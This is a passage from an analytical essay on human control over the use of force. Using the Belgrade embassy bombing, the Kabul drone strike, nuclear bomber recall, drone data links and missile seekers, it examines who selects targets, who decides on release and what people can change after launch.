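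The later checks failed because they relied on the same bad information. American databases, including the list of buildings that pilots must not attack, still had the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Staff at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, so the two agreed. Satellite photographs showed no flag or seal. The embassy's address was in the telephone book, and some American officials knew where the building was, but none of the reviewers asked them.

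This is the danger in spreading control across an organisation, as Ekelhof describes it. Suppose three reviewers each miss one mistake in ten. If they check independently, all three miss the same mistake one time in a thousand. If they all consult the same database, that may rise to one in ten, and the target file will still show three approvals.

Pickering said the crew could not have made out a flag at night, at its speed and height, so nothing it could see gave it reason to withhold release. It also had no reason to refuse the order, because it believed it was attacking a military procurement office, which would have been a lawful target. Pickering concluded that the crews "bear no responsibility", and Hamre agreed that nothing in the execution of the mission had contributed to the mistake.

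Recall came closer to working. An intelligence officer who had learned of the proposed target by chance remembered that the procurement headquarters was a block away from it. On 4 May the officer telephoned the task force in Naples to point this out, and that evening found information that tended to confirm the discrepancy, but left for a training course without passing it on. On the afternoon of 7 May the officer saw that the building was on that night's list, called Naples again and learned that the aircraft was on its way. Staff in Europe later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. Nobody took the question to a senior commander. Tenet thought that senior managers might have been able to stop the strike if they had heard about the officer's doubts.

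The encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* records that in October 1999 *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* disputed the official account, citing anonymous sources who said that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately. Tenet had told Congress that no one knowingly targeted it. The official account deserves some caution because the government was explaining its own mistake, but it is detailed and embarrassing to several agencies. If the newspapers were right, the failure lay with whoever chose the target, and the crew would have been no better informed.

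Hamre also gave figures for the different kinds of failure. NATO had attacked more than 900 targets, and the Pentagon knew of 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten of them, including the train strike, the weapon destroyed the right target but also killed civilians. A crew with a better view or more time might have prevented some of those deaths. Three cases resulted from human error in identifying the target and two from mechanical failure. The embassy strike was, to his knowledge, the only one in which planners had located the target in the wrong building. Investigators had not yet explained the other 14 cases, so these figures can't show which power would have saved the most lives.

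### Recall, and weapons that cannot come back

Leaders sometimes stop conventional strikes at the last moment. In June 2019, Trump wrote that he had halted an attack on Iran ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him 150 people might die, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). He said no aircraft had taken off, but accounts differed. In June 2025, he publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home from a retaliatory strike on Iran. Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025) reported that Israel dropped most of the targets and attacked a single radar.

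Recall matters far more in nuclear war, where a commander may have to respond to a warning that could be false. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command used a procedure called positive control. In a 1958 test, it kept B-52 bombers continuously in the air on a route over Canada and Greenland, with nuclear weapons aboard in the later part of the test. Headquarters sent the crews regular radio messages that needed no answer, and a different message would have committed them to combat. Without that order, crews would have stayed in their orbits and eventually returned to base (Burr 2010).

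Positive control is safer than ordering a crew to attack unless it is recalled, because a crew whose radio fails will turn back instead of attacking. Trump's two-stage order in 2025 looks similar, but it would only have been positive control if the crews had instructions to turn around unless they received the final go-ahead.

The procedure relied heavily on the crews. A former B-52 pilot whom Burr cites wrote that, contrary to what films of the time suggested, the aircraft had no electronic lock to prevent the crew from arming and dropping its weapons. A crew that could refuse an order to attack might also attack without one. Keeping armed bombers in the air also risked accidents, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive debris.

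No equivalent procedure exists for ballistic missiles in flight. According to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), analysts working for the US National Security Council around 1960 counted recall as an important advantage of bombers and doubted that the country should launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. Engineers could in principle build missiles that self-destruct on a signal, but an adversary who learned the signal could use it to stop the attack.

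The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of incoming missiles. With bombers, a president could use that time to get the aircraft off the ground and then wait for better information. A president who relied on land-based missiles might have to fire them before the incoming warheads destroyed them, and could not recall them if the alarm proved false. American warning staff received a false alarm of this kind on 9 November 1979. William Odom, a White House military adviser, had argued that autumn against the option of launching under attack because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Harold Brown, the defense secretary, supported the option because an adversary who expected the missiles to be gone would have less reason to attack them. The option may well deter an attack, but it leaves people very little time to check that one has begun.

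Bombers generally lose the advantage as soon as their crews launch long-range missiles of their own.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union dealt with the shortage of time differently. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how, in the early Soviet missile force, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general-purpose military communication system. An attack that destroyed the leadership might therefore have prevented retaliation. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a system to ensure that the Soviet Union could still retaliate after such an attack.

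American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), a former American missile officer, identified the launches in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* as an exercise of a system that, he wrote, allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if an attack had killed the top commanders or cut them off. The first missile is usually thought to have broadcast a launch order that triggered the second.

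Nicholas Thompson gave a different account in *Wired* in 2009. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he wrote that the system bypassed the normal chain of command and gave one person in a hidden bunker the authority to launch. Sources therefore disagree on whether Perimeter removed humans from the final decision or moved the decision to a junior officer. Its present status is also uncertain. Thompson's claims that it came into service in 1985 and was still running were based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Yarynich's testimony is better evidence than rumour, but it can't establish how the system works today.

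If Thompson was right, a human was in the loop, but that person may have had little control. The officer would have known that the link to Moscow was dead and that instruments indicated a nuclear attack, with little means of checking either. This resembles the position of the operator who sees only the words "missile launcher", but with far more at stake. The officer could still have refused, unlike an automatic relay. Yarynich and others have argued that Perimeter made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. That argument applies to both versions, but a faulty sensor would have been much more dangerous in the automatic one.

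### The B-21

The US Air Force is developing the B-21 Raider to replace the B-2. It has described the design as suitable for both crewed and uncrewed operation, but when it unveiled the aircraft in December 2022, it said it had not decided to fly it without a crew. It does not appear to have announced such a decision since.

Colonel Josh Wiitala, who commanded the 2025 mission, told NewsNation that only the B-2, and later the B-21, could carry a 30,000-pound bomb from the middle of the United States to a deeply buried target anywhere in the world. This is a good argument for a large stealth bomber, but it has no obvious bearing on whether pilots should be inside, since an uncrewed version could carry the same bomb to the same coordinates. At a target like Fordow, where the pilots could see little that mattered, removing them might reduce human control only slightly, as long as the radio link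 held. The reduction would be greater on a mission where a crew could see the target and had time to react to it, or where the link failed and nobody aboard could decide to turn back.

### The four questions

Whichever weapon the bomber carries, the first two answers are the same as for an unguided bomb. People select the target, and the crew decides, within its orders, whether to release the weapon. Until the weapon is released, other people can recall the crew if they can reach it. The remaining answers depend on the weapon.

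| | Laser-guided bomb | Satellite-guided bomb | Long-range cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew knows at release | Its briefing and usually a live view of the target | Its briefing and perhaps a radar image | Its briefing |
| What people can change afterwards | The aimpoint, for a few seconds | Nothing, in the standard version | Nothing, without a data link |
| How long the weapon then acts | Usually under a minute | About a minute | From minutes to a few hours |
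| Over what area | Within a few kilometres of the laser spot | Around the stored coordinates | Along a route of hundreds of kilometres |
| Against what | Whatever the laser marks | Whatever stands at the coordinates | Whatever stands at the aimpoint, or whatever a seeker accepts |

In the American system, the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A bomber crew that has received a valid order may still be physically able to refuse it or turn back, while a missile crew can no longer refuse once the missile has launched.

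## Uncrewed aircraft: control through a data link

Like a bomber crew, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft can withhold a weapon, refuse an order or turn back when recalled. It usually has more time and more help than a bomber crew, but it sits in a building that may be thousands of kilometres away, and everything it sees or commands has to pass over a data link. If the link fails, the aircraft can follow only its stored instructions.

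### Flying and firing the MQ-9

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that can stay in the air for most of a day. Its remote crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025). The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, while the sensor operator points the cameras and the laser. British crews add a third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, according to Forces News' *Royal Air Force Reaper MQ-9A on Operation Shader*.

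The 162nd Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes how American squadrons divide each flight between two crews, an arrangement known as remote split operations. A crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Another crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a satellite link.

Delay is one good reason for the split. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down, and the crew's response takes at least as long to travel back. Compressing, encrypting and relaying the video adds more, and estimates of the total usually run from one to two seconds. In two seconds, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 metres. A crew can tolerate this delay while the aircraft circles at altitude on autopilot, but not while landing it in a crosswind.

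The aircraft carries infrared, daylight and low-light cameras and a laser that measures distance and marks targets, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Besides the crew, British imagery analysts study the video and pass their findings to the people who decide whether to attack, as Forces News' *The Reaper drone and the analyst behind the RAF's lethal unmanned* explains.

A drone crew, like a bomber crew, usually fires only after analysts, lawyers and an officer with engagement authority have approved the attack, and the crew can still decide not to fire. *RAF Reaper Drone Footage Shows The Moment A Hellfire Missile Stops* (The Aviationist, 2017) quotes a Royal Air Force statement that the Reaper cannot use a weapon unless its flight crew commands it to. The RAF also said that a full collateral damage assessment precedes every weapon release, whether the aircraft is crewed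 or not.

The usual weapon is the Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile. If it averages 300 metres per second, it takes about 27 seconds to cover eight kilometres, and the sensor operator can still divert it for most of that time. The link delay shortens this period. Suppose a child runs into view three seconds before impact and the link takes one second in each direction. The crew sees the child with two seconds left, and even if they react instantly, their command reaches the aircraft with one second left. A crew in a cockpit would probably be too late as well, because the missile needs time to turn.

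The Reaper can also carry satellite-guided bombs. After releasing one of the standard type, the drone's crew has no more control over it than a bomber crew would.

### What the crew can know

The Reaper's great advantage is that it gives its crews more time, because one crew can take over from another while the aircraft stays overhead. Crews can watch a house for days and learn who lives there and when the children come home. They can also telephone a lawyer or ask an analyst to replay the video. A bomber crew passing over the same house at night has minutes at most.

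An incident described in The Conversation shows how a crew can use that time. A British Reaper crew had legal clearance to kill a Taliban fighter, whose identity several intelligence sources had confirmed. Just before release, the sensor operator thought he glimpsed another person coming into view. The pilot had seen nothing and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire, but they talked it over and aborted the attack. This single case, recounted by a researcher who thought critics had misjudged such crews, can't show how often crews hold fire. But it shows that a remote crew can act as the fail-safe that Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for.

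The same incident shows a weakness of the camera, since the possible bystander was at the edge of its view. A camera zoomed in far enough to show a person clearly covers only a small piece of ground. The crew also can't look out of a window or ask people who live nearby. They can see a man put a container into a car, but not what is in the container or why he wants it.

A drone can also observe a target for a long time only if the enemy can't shoot it down. The article in The Conversation estimated that Reapers "would not last five minutes" against competent air defences. In a strategic strike on a well-defended country, a drone like the Reaper might have to fire quickly or stay away, and its crew would then lose most of their advantage over a bomber crew.

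### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car that the drone's controllers believed was part of a second attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

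General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave a timeline in a briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, about imminent threats. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that the Americans associated with ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 a.m. and someone handed its occupants a bag.

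The Americans followed the car for eight hours. They saw men unload bags and jugs at another compound, and later load items that the Americans thought were explosives. At 4.51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and at 4.53 the missile hit it. The people watching had reported two adult men and thought the area was clear of civilians. To reduce the risk to bystanders, they fired while the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it.

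The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and one of his stops was its office. The supposed explosives were containers of water, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review, and his team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of law and no negligence, and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. He recommended a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

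The data link seems to have worked here, since the child was visible on the video, but people missed it. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", because the team had watched the car for eight hours. But by his own timeline, it had watched the car in that courtyard for only about two minutes. Most of the people who died had never been in the car that day.

Watching for longer can also make people more confident without making them better informed. Suppose analysts think there is a one-in-ten chance that a car belongs to a bomber. They then see five actions, such as loading jugs, that an aid worker is just as likely to do. Their estimate should stay at one in ten. If they wrongly treat each action as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and their estimate rises to 78 per cent.

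Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that Said defended the team by pointing out that he had weeks to review the data and they had hours. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but it's less persuasive about the system, because signs of civilians emerged within hours. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reported that one witness heard of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, and that within three hours analysts believed three children had died.

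Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one carried out under such pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected that the case raised doubts about the methods underlying the whole programme. Time pressure probably explains why nobody checked the courtyard properly, but not why analysts mistook a day of aid work for preparations for a bombing, which could also happen outside an emergency.

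Formally, one person decided on the Kabul strike. A spokesman said in a briefing published by the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) that the commander of the strike cell held the engagement authority and made the decision. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) nevertheless reports that Said described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. McKenzie publicly accepted full responsibility, but in a later briefing, also published by the department, the spokesman said that he did not expect "issues of personal accountability". The strike therefore involved a decision that looked informed, a positive human act and a general who took the blame, yet it still seems to fall well short of what Article 36 intended.

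### When the link fails

A link can fail because of jamming, a faulty satellite, a hill that blocks the signal or a steep turn that points the antenna in the wrong direction. Designers have to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do when the link fails, and that decision can matter more than anything the crew does during the mission.

A Reaper that loses its data link normally follows a stored route towards a place where a crew can regain contact. It can't fire on its own, so losing the link prevents any new attack. This resembles the Strategic Air Command's positive control of its bombers, which turned back unless they received an order to attack. Losing the link can still be dangerous. In September 2009, an American fighter shot down a Reaper over northern Afghanistan after the drone's crew had lost control of it and it was heading for the border. If the link fails while a Hellfire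 is in flight, the camera turret may automatically keep the laser on the target, but nobody can aim it elsewhere.

Other aircraft continue along a preset route. For a surveillance drone, this is usually harmless. An armed aircraft may also continue without attacking if its weapons still need a command. But if the aircraft is itself the weapon, as with one-way drones sent to stored coordinates, continuing the route means carrying out the attack.

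In a third design, the aircraft completes an attack on a target that a person has already marked and decided to strike. The person loses only the chance to change that decision. How much that matters depends on how long the remaining flight takes and whether the software keeps tracking the same object.

Flying home is the safest of these designs for bystanders, but it lets the enemy stop an attack easily by jamming the data link. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal reaches it 2,500 times more strongly, leaving aside differences in antennas and terrain. If an armed force's drones turn back whenever they are jammed, most of its attacks near any defended target will fail. This is the main military argument for letting the aircraft finish its attack, and it is a strong one.

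### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Operators fly many of the smaller drones by watching video from a camera in the nose. Operators often lose contact in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or comes close to a jammer.

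Terminal guidance covers this final stretch. The operator places a box over a vehicle on the screen. Software stores the appearance of that part of the image, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, less than half the time a bomb takes to fall from 10,000 metres. In those 20 seconds, someone walking at normal speed can cover about 28 metres, enough to reach the vehicle from a nearby house.

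Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The figures don't appear to come from a controlled trial, and people who build or use these systems have reasons to be enthusiastic about them. Even a much smaller gain would explain why both sides want the technology.

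A success rate also doesn't measure whether the operator marked the right target. The tracker can make mistakes too. If the marked vehicle passes behind a tree and another comes out, the software may follow the second one, so the drone attacks a vehicle that nobody chose.

A tracker follows one marked object, while a recogniser looks for any object of a certain type. A drone that only tracks fits the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the operator has selected the target. A drone that loses the marked truck and then searches for another has made a new selection, and seems to count as autonomous under the same definition. The two drones may have identical airframes and cameras, and an update could turn one into the other.

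Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without any radio signal. The operator can see the target and turn the drone away almost until impact. The fibre limits range and can snag or break, so it won't suit every attack, but it weakens the claim that jamming compels armed forces to give up control to autonomous systems.

### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

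On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian long-range bomber bases with small drones it had hidden in trucks and launched from nearby. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took more than a year and a half to prepare.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused about $7 billion of damage. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire at bases in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, and said it had repelled the other attacks. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Commercial satellite images showed roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. The independent evidence supports a much smaller figure than Ukraine's, but satellite images can miss damage such as a hole in a wing, so they don't disprove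 the SBU's claim.

There is less evidence about how the drones were controlled. Operators reportedly connected to them through Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal, switched to artificial intelligence and continued along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically at the designated targets. The videos it released show drones descending slowly onto parked bombers, which is consistent with a person flying them. A drone that has lost its signal can't send video, so the SBU's statement is so far the only evidence that any of the drones operated autonomously.

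If the SBU's account is accurate, these drones combined a preset route with an attack on a designated target. This is one of the easier cases to defend, because planners had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft long before, bombers are large and distinctive, and few civilians are likely to be near them on a military airfield. The same software would be much more likely to hit the wrong target or harm civilians if it were used against trucks on a public road.

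### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, are jet-powered drones meant to accompany fighters such as the F-35 and carry extra sensors and weapons into places where commanders would rather not risk a pilot. Unlike the Reaper, they fly mostly autonomously.

In June 2026, the US Air Force awarded the first production contracts for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and Anduril for the FQ-44A (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). At the time, the Air Force secretary expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September, the plan was to have at least 500 by 2032, along with 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

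The aircraft have begun to fire missiles, but so far only at digital targets. In July, a prototype of Anduril's YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target digital, an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, in the programme's first launch from an internal weapons bay, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, published on 1 December. These tests show that the aircraft can release a missile on command, but they can't show how well the software distinguishes a hostile aircraft from an airliner.

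Other countries had already fired air-to-air missiles from drones. A Turkish Kizilelma fired one in late November 2025, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a real target aircraft with an AIM-120 that December, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force* (2026).

In the July test, Anduril's software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A person on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. New Atlas attributes the human order to a US protocol that forbids autonomous release. Directive 3000.09 contains no general ban on autonomous release, so the requirement is better understood as a policy for this programme, which the Air Force could change.

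CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an official statement. In the same statement, however, General Dale White said the tests showed that the aircraft could carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The policy and White's description are compatible if the pilot approves one identified target and the computer handles the timing. They would be much harder to reconcile if the parameters were an area and a type of aircraft, and the computer could attack whatever matched.

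Autonomy in flying and autonomy in attack need separate names because how much of the flying a computer does is a poor guide to who controls the use of force. A drone can take off, navigate, avoid collisions and hold formation by itself while a person decides on every shot. A pilot can also fly an aircraft by hand and launch a missile that picks its own target.

Software that chooses where to fly and where to point the radar also influences which targets the operator hears about. If a fighter pilot supervises four drones and each needs a decision every two minutes, the pilot has 30 seconds per decision if they spend no time flying the fighter. Under that pressure, the pilot may accept what the computer proposes without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. The July test had a person on the ground and a simulated target, so it provides little evidence about this risk.

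The software may also change more often than the aircraft. Six companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force has built the system so that it can move programs between aircraft. It plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027. Competition may well produce better software, but a pilot who has learned how one version behaves may misjudge the next. Both Horowitz and Scharre's third component and Cummings's certification seem to require new testing and training for each version.

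The Air Force promises that the operator will keep command of the aircraft "at all times", but no radio link can guarantee that against a capable enemy. The Air Force did not explain in its July statement what a CCA will do if it loses contact after an operator has approved an attack. The aircraft could cancel the attack, as a Reaper would, or complete it, as a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance would.

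### Who controls what

The answers below assume a Reaper armed with a Hellfire, a small attack drone that tracks a marked object, and a CCA used as the Air Force has promised. For the attack drone, "release" means committing it to its final run.

| | MQ-9 Reaper | Drone with terminal guidance | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | Commanders and analysts, sometimes with the crew | The operator, by marking it on the screen | Software may find and propose it; a person must approve it |
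| Who decides on release? | The crew, after clearance from whoever holds engagement authority | The operator | A human operator; the computer carries out the order |
| What can people change or stop afterwards? | The missile's aimpoint, until the last few seconds, if the link holds | The whole attack while the link holds; nothing once it fails | The aircraft's course, if the link holds; probably little about the missile once its own radar has taken over |
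| For how long, over what area and against what does it then act without a human? | Normally not at all; if the link fails, the missile flies on for up to about half a minute towards the laser spot | Often under half a minute, over a few hundred metres, against whatever the tracker is following | Up to a few minutes, over tens of kilometres, against what the missile's radar detects near the expected position |

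## Missiles and loitering munitions: control before and after launch

A drone's crew can keep making decisions while the data link holds, but people who launch a missile make most of their decisions before launch. How much they leave to the missile depends largely on how it finds its target. Some missiles fly to stored coordinates. Others find the aimpoint by matching a stored image, or search an area for anything that fits a target profile. A missile can combine these methods, for example by flying to a set location and then switching on a seeker. Loitering munitions, which are expendable weapons that wait over an area before attacking, use the same methods more slowly. Manufacturers and armed forces keep the details of these weapons' seekers and software secret.

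### Flying to coordinates

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile that ships and submarines launch at land targets up to about 1,600 kilometres away. Planners load a route and an aimpoint before launch. In flight, the missile calculates its position from its own accelerations and from satellite signals. It can also compare the height of the ground with a stored map, and the view from a downward-facing camera with stored pictures of places on the route. These comparisons keep the missile on course when an enemy jams the satellite signals, but they give no information about who is inside the target building.

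At about 880 kilometres an hour, the longest flights take nearly two hours. The versions that the US Navy has received since 2004 have a satellite data link, so controllers can send the missile to another target or make it circle while they decide. The link helps only if someone is still gathering information about the target and can reach the controllers in time.

One-way attack drones do a similar job cheaply. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, is a propeller-driven drone with a warhead in the nose. In its basic form, it flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour to coordinates loaded before launch, and nobody can recall it. A flight of 1,000 kilometres takes about five and a half hours, compared with about 45 seconds for an unguided bomb to fall from 10,000 metres. The drone isn't an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because people choose where it strikes and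 it doesn't select targets itself. Some later Russian models reportedly carry cameras and radio links that let an operator steer them.

Guiding a weapon to stored coordinates works best against targets that don't move. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Soldiers told CBS that before the war they had seen intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list. It is unclear how the drone found the building, but stored coordinates would have been enough.

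In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Article 36 described guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs as applying force to a "where and when". A person judges that the target will be in a certain place at a certain time, so the weapon doesn't need a description of the target. A missile or drone sent to coordinates works the same way, but the person's judgement has to stay correct for much longer. A judgement about the position of a bridge usually will, but one about who is in a house is much less likely to.

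### Matching a stored image

Storm Shadow is a British and French cruise missile that aircraft launch at bunkers, bridges and other fixed targets from more than 250 kilometres away. For most of the flight, it navigates much as a Tomahawk does. Near the target it climbs, drops its nose cover and takes pictures with an infrared camera. Software compares the pictures with an image that planners stored before the mission and steers the missile to the matching aimpoint.

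If the software finds no match, the missile can fly on and crash at a place planners chose because it would do little harm there. People make this decision in advance, just as they decide what a drone will do if its link fails. Having a planned crash site protects people if the missile has drifted off course or if someone has demolished the target building. The planners also have to decide how close a match must be. The missile may miss a valid target because of a little smoke or a new roof if they require a very close match, but it may hit a similar building next door if they accept a loose one.

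An image match can confirm that a missile has found the building in the picture, but not what people use the building for. If planners had loaded an image of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it to be the procurement headquarters, a Storm Shadow could have matched it perfectly. The standard version of the missile has no data link, so nobody could have corrected the mistake after launch.

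### Searching for whatever fits

Article 36 distinguishes weapons aimed at coordinates from weapons that strike whatever matches a target profile. Users of the second kind set the profile, an area and a period, but don't know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The profile can be as simple as a weight: an anti-vehicle mine may explode under anything that presses on it with more than about 150 kilograms, whether that is an army truck or a farmer's tractor. A narrower profile spares more civilians but makes the weapon miss more of its intended targets. Article 36 argues that commanders have to know everything that fits the profile, including the things they don't want to hit.

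In the early 1980s, the US Navy fielded a weapon of this kind, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk. The crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If its radar found nothing there, the missile flew a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The radar probably could not reliably distinguish a warship from a tanker. The Navy never used the missile in combat and later retired it.

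Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars. Its users launch it towards an area where they expect air defences, and it circles there for hours. When it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, it dives at the antenna. Its users don't have to know beforehand that this particular radar exists, so Harpy fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

Harpy's target profile is much narrower than one based on weight or heat, because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. But the signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings. If an army parks the radar beside a school, Harpy will still dive at it, and nobody will weigh the risk to the children against the value of the radar at that moment.

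Harop, a later weapon from the same company, Israel Aerospace Industries, has a camera and a data link. An operator watches the video, chooses a target and orders the attack. The operator can also break off the dive and send the weapon back to circling, so an operator who noticed the school could wait or choose another target. Some public descriptions say Harop can also home in on radars by itself. If so, human control depends on the mode its users choose, and an outside observer who sees only the wreckage may not be able to tell which mode they used.

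Harpy needs no communications link, which is an advantage near air defences, where jamming is likely. Harop's operator can see more but may lose contact there. Harpy's independence is much easier to justify over a desert full of missile batteries than over a city.

### Five launchers and two hundred trucks

The difficulty is greater when civilian objects resemble the target. Suppose a weapon searches an area for mobile missile launchers, and that in tests its seeker recognised 95 per cent of launchers and mistook only 2 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. The area contains 5 launchers and 200 trucks. On average, the seeker will detect:

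- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 launchers
- 200 × 0.02 = 4 trucks

Launchers therefore make up 4.75 of 8.75 detections, or about 54 per cent. If the weapon attacks based on a single detection, it has about a 46 per cent chance of attacking a civilian truck.

The test result of 95 per cent is the chance that the seeker recognises a launcher. The commander needs to know the chance that a detection really is a launcher, which depends on the traffic. For the same seeker, that chance would be about 92 per cent with 20 trucks in the area and about 11 per cent with 2,000. A commander who knows how the seeker performed in tests but not what is on the roads can't make an informed decision about using it.

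To make it more likely that a detection is a launcher, the commander can restrict the search to an area and a time with little civilian traffic, and can have a person check each detection. A checker who rejected nine of every ten trucks mistaken for launchers, and no real launchers, would raise the share of accepted detections that are launchers from 54 to 92 per cent. This assumes the checker has time to look and can see something the seeker missed. Removing nine-tenths of the trucks from the search area would raise the share by the same amount.

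The figures are also averages, and a seeker's mistakes may not be spread evenly. If one local haulage firm uses trucks shaped like launchers, the weapon may misidentify all of them as launchers.

The United States developed a weapon for much the same task after it had trouble finding Iraqi launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly about 110 kilometres, search about 160 square kilometres and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. Its tests were successful, but the Department of Defense never fielded it. CNAS attributes this to concern about unintended attacks, a risk that grew with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let people supervise the weapon, but it would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

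If fired at a nearby target, the weapon would have had more fuel left to search a larger area, which could have exposed more civilian traffic to it unless someone had also limited the search. CNAS presents the decision as proof that the American military will give up a promising weapon it can't trust. The decision is good evidence of caution at the time, but a government losing a war might accept the same risk.

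### How Brimstone gained a laser

Engineers added human control to Brimstone, a missile that already worked without it. The Royal Air Force introduced Brimstone in 2005 to attack columns of tanks. Its seeker uses a short-wavelength radar, and software compares the echoes with stored patterns of armoured vehicles. An aircraft could launch several missiles at a column and turn away, leaving each one to find a vehicle. The crew could set where the seeker began searching, to keep the search away from friendly troops.

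In Afghanistan, insurgents drove ordinary vehicles on roads full of civilian traffic rather than moving in tank columns, and British rules of engagement required a person to identify the target and keep control of the attack. A missile that selected its own target was of little use there, so the manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser sensor to the existing missiles. The RAF began to receive this dual-mode version in 2008. A crew member or a soldier on the ground can now mark a chosen vehicle with a laser, as with a laser-guided bomb, and the radar can help the missile hit the vehicle if it moves.

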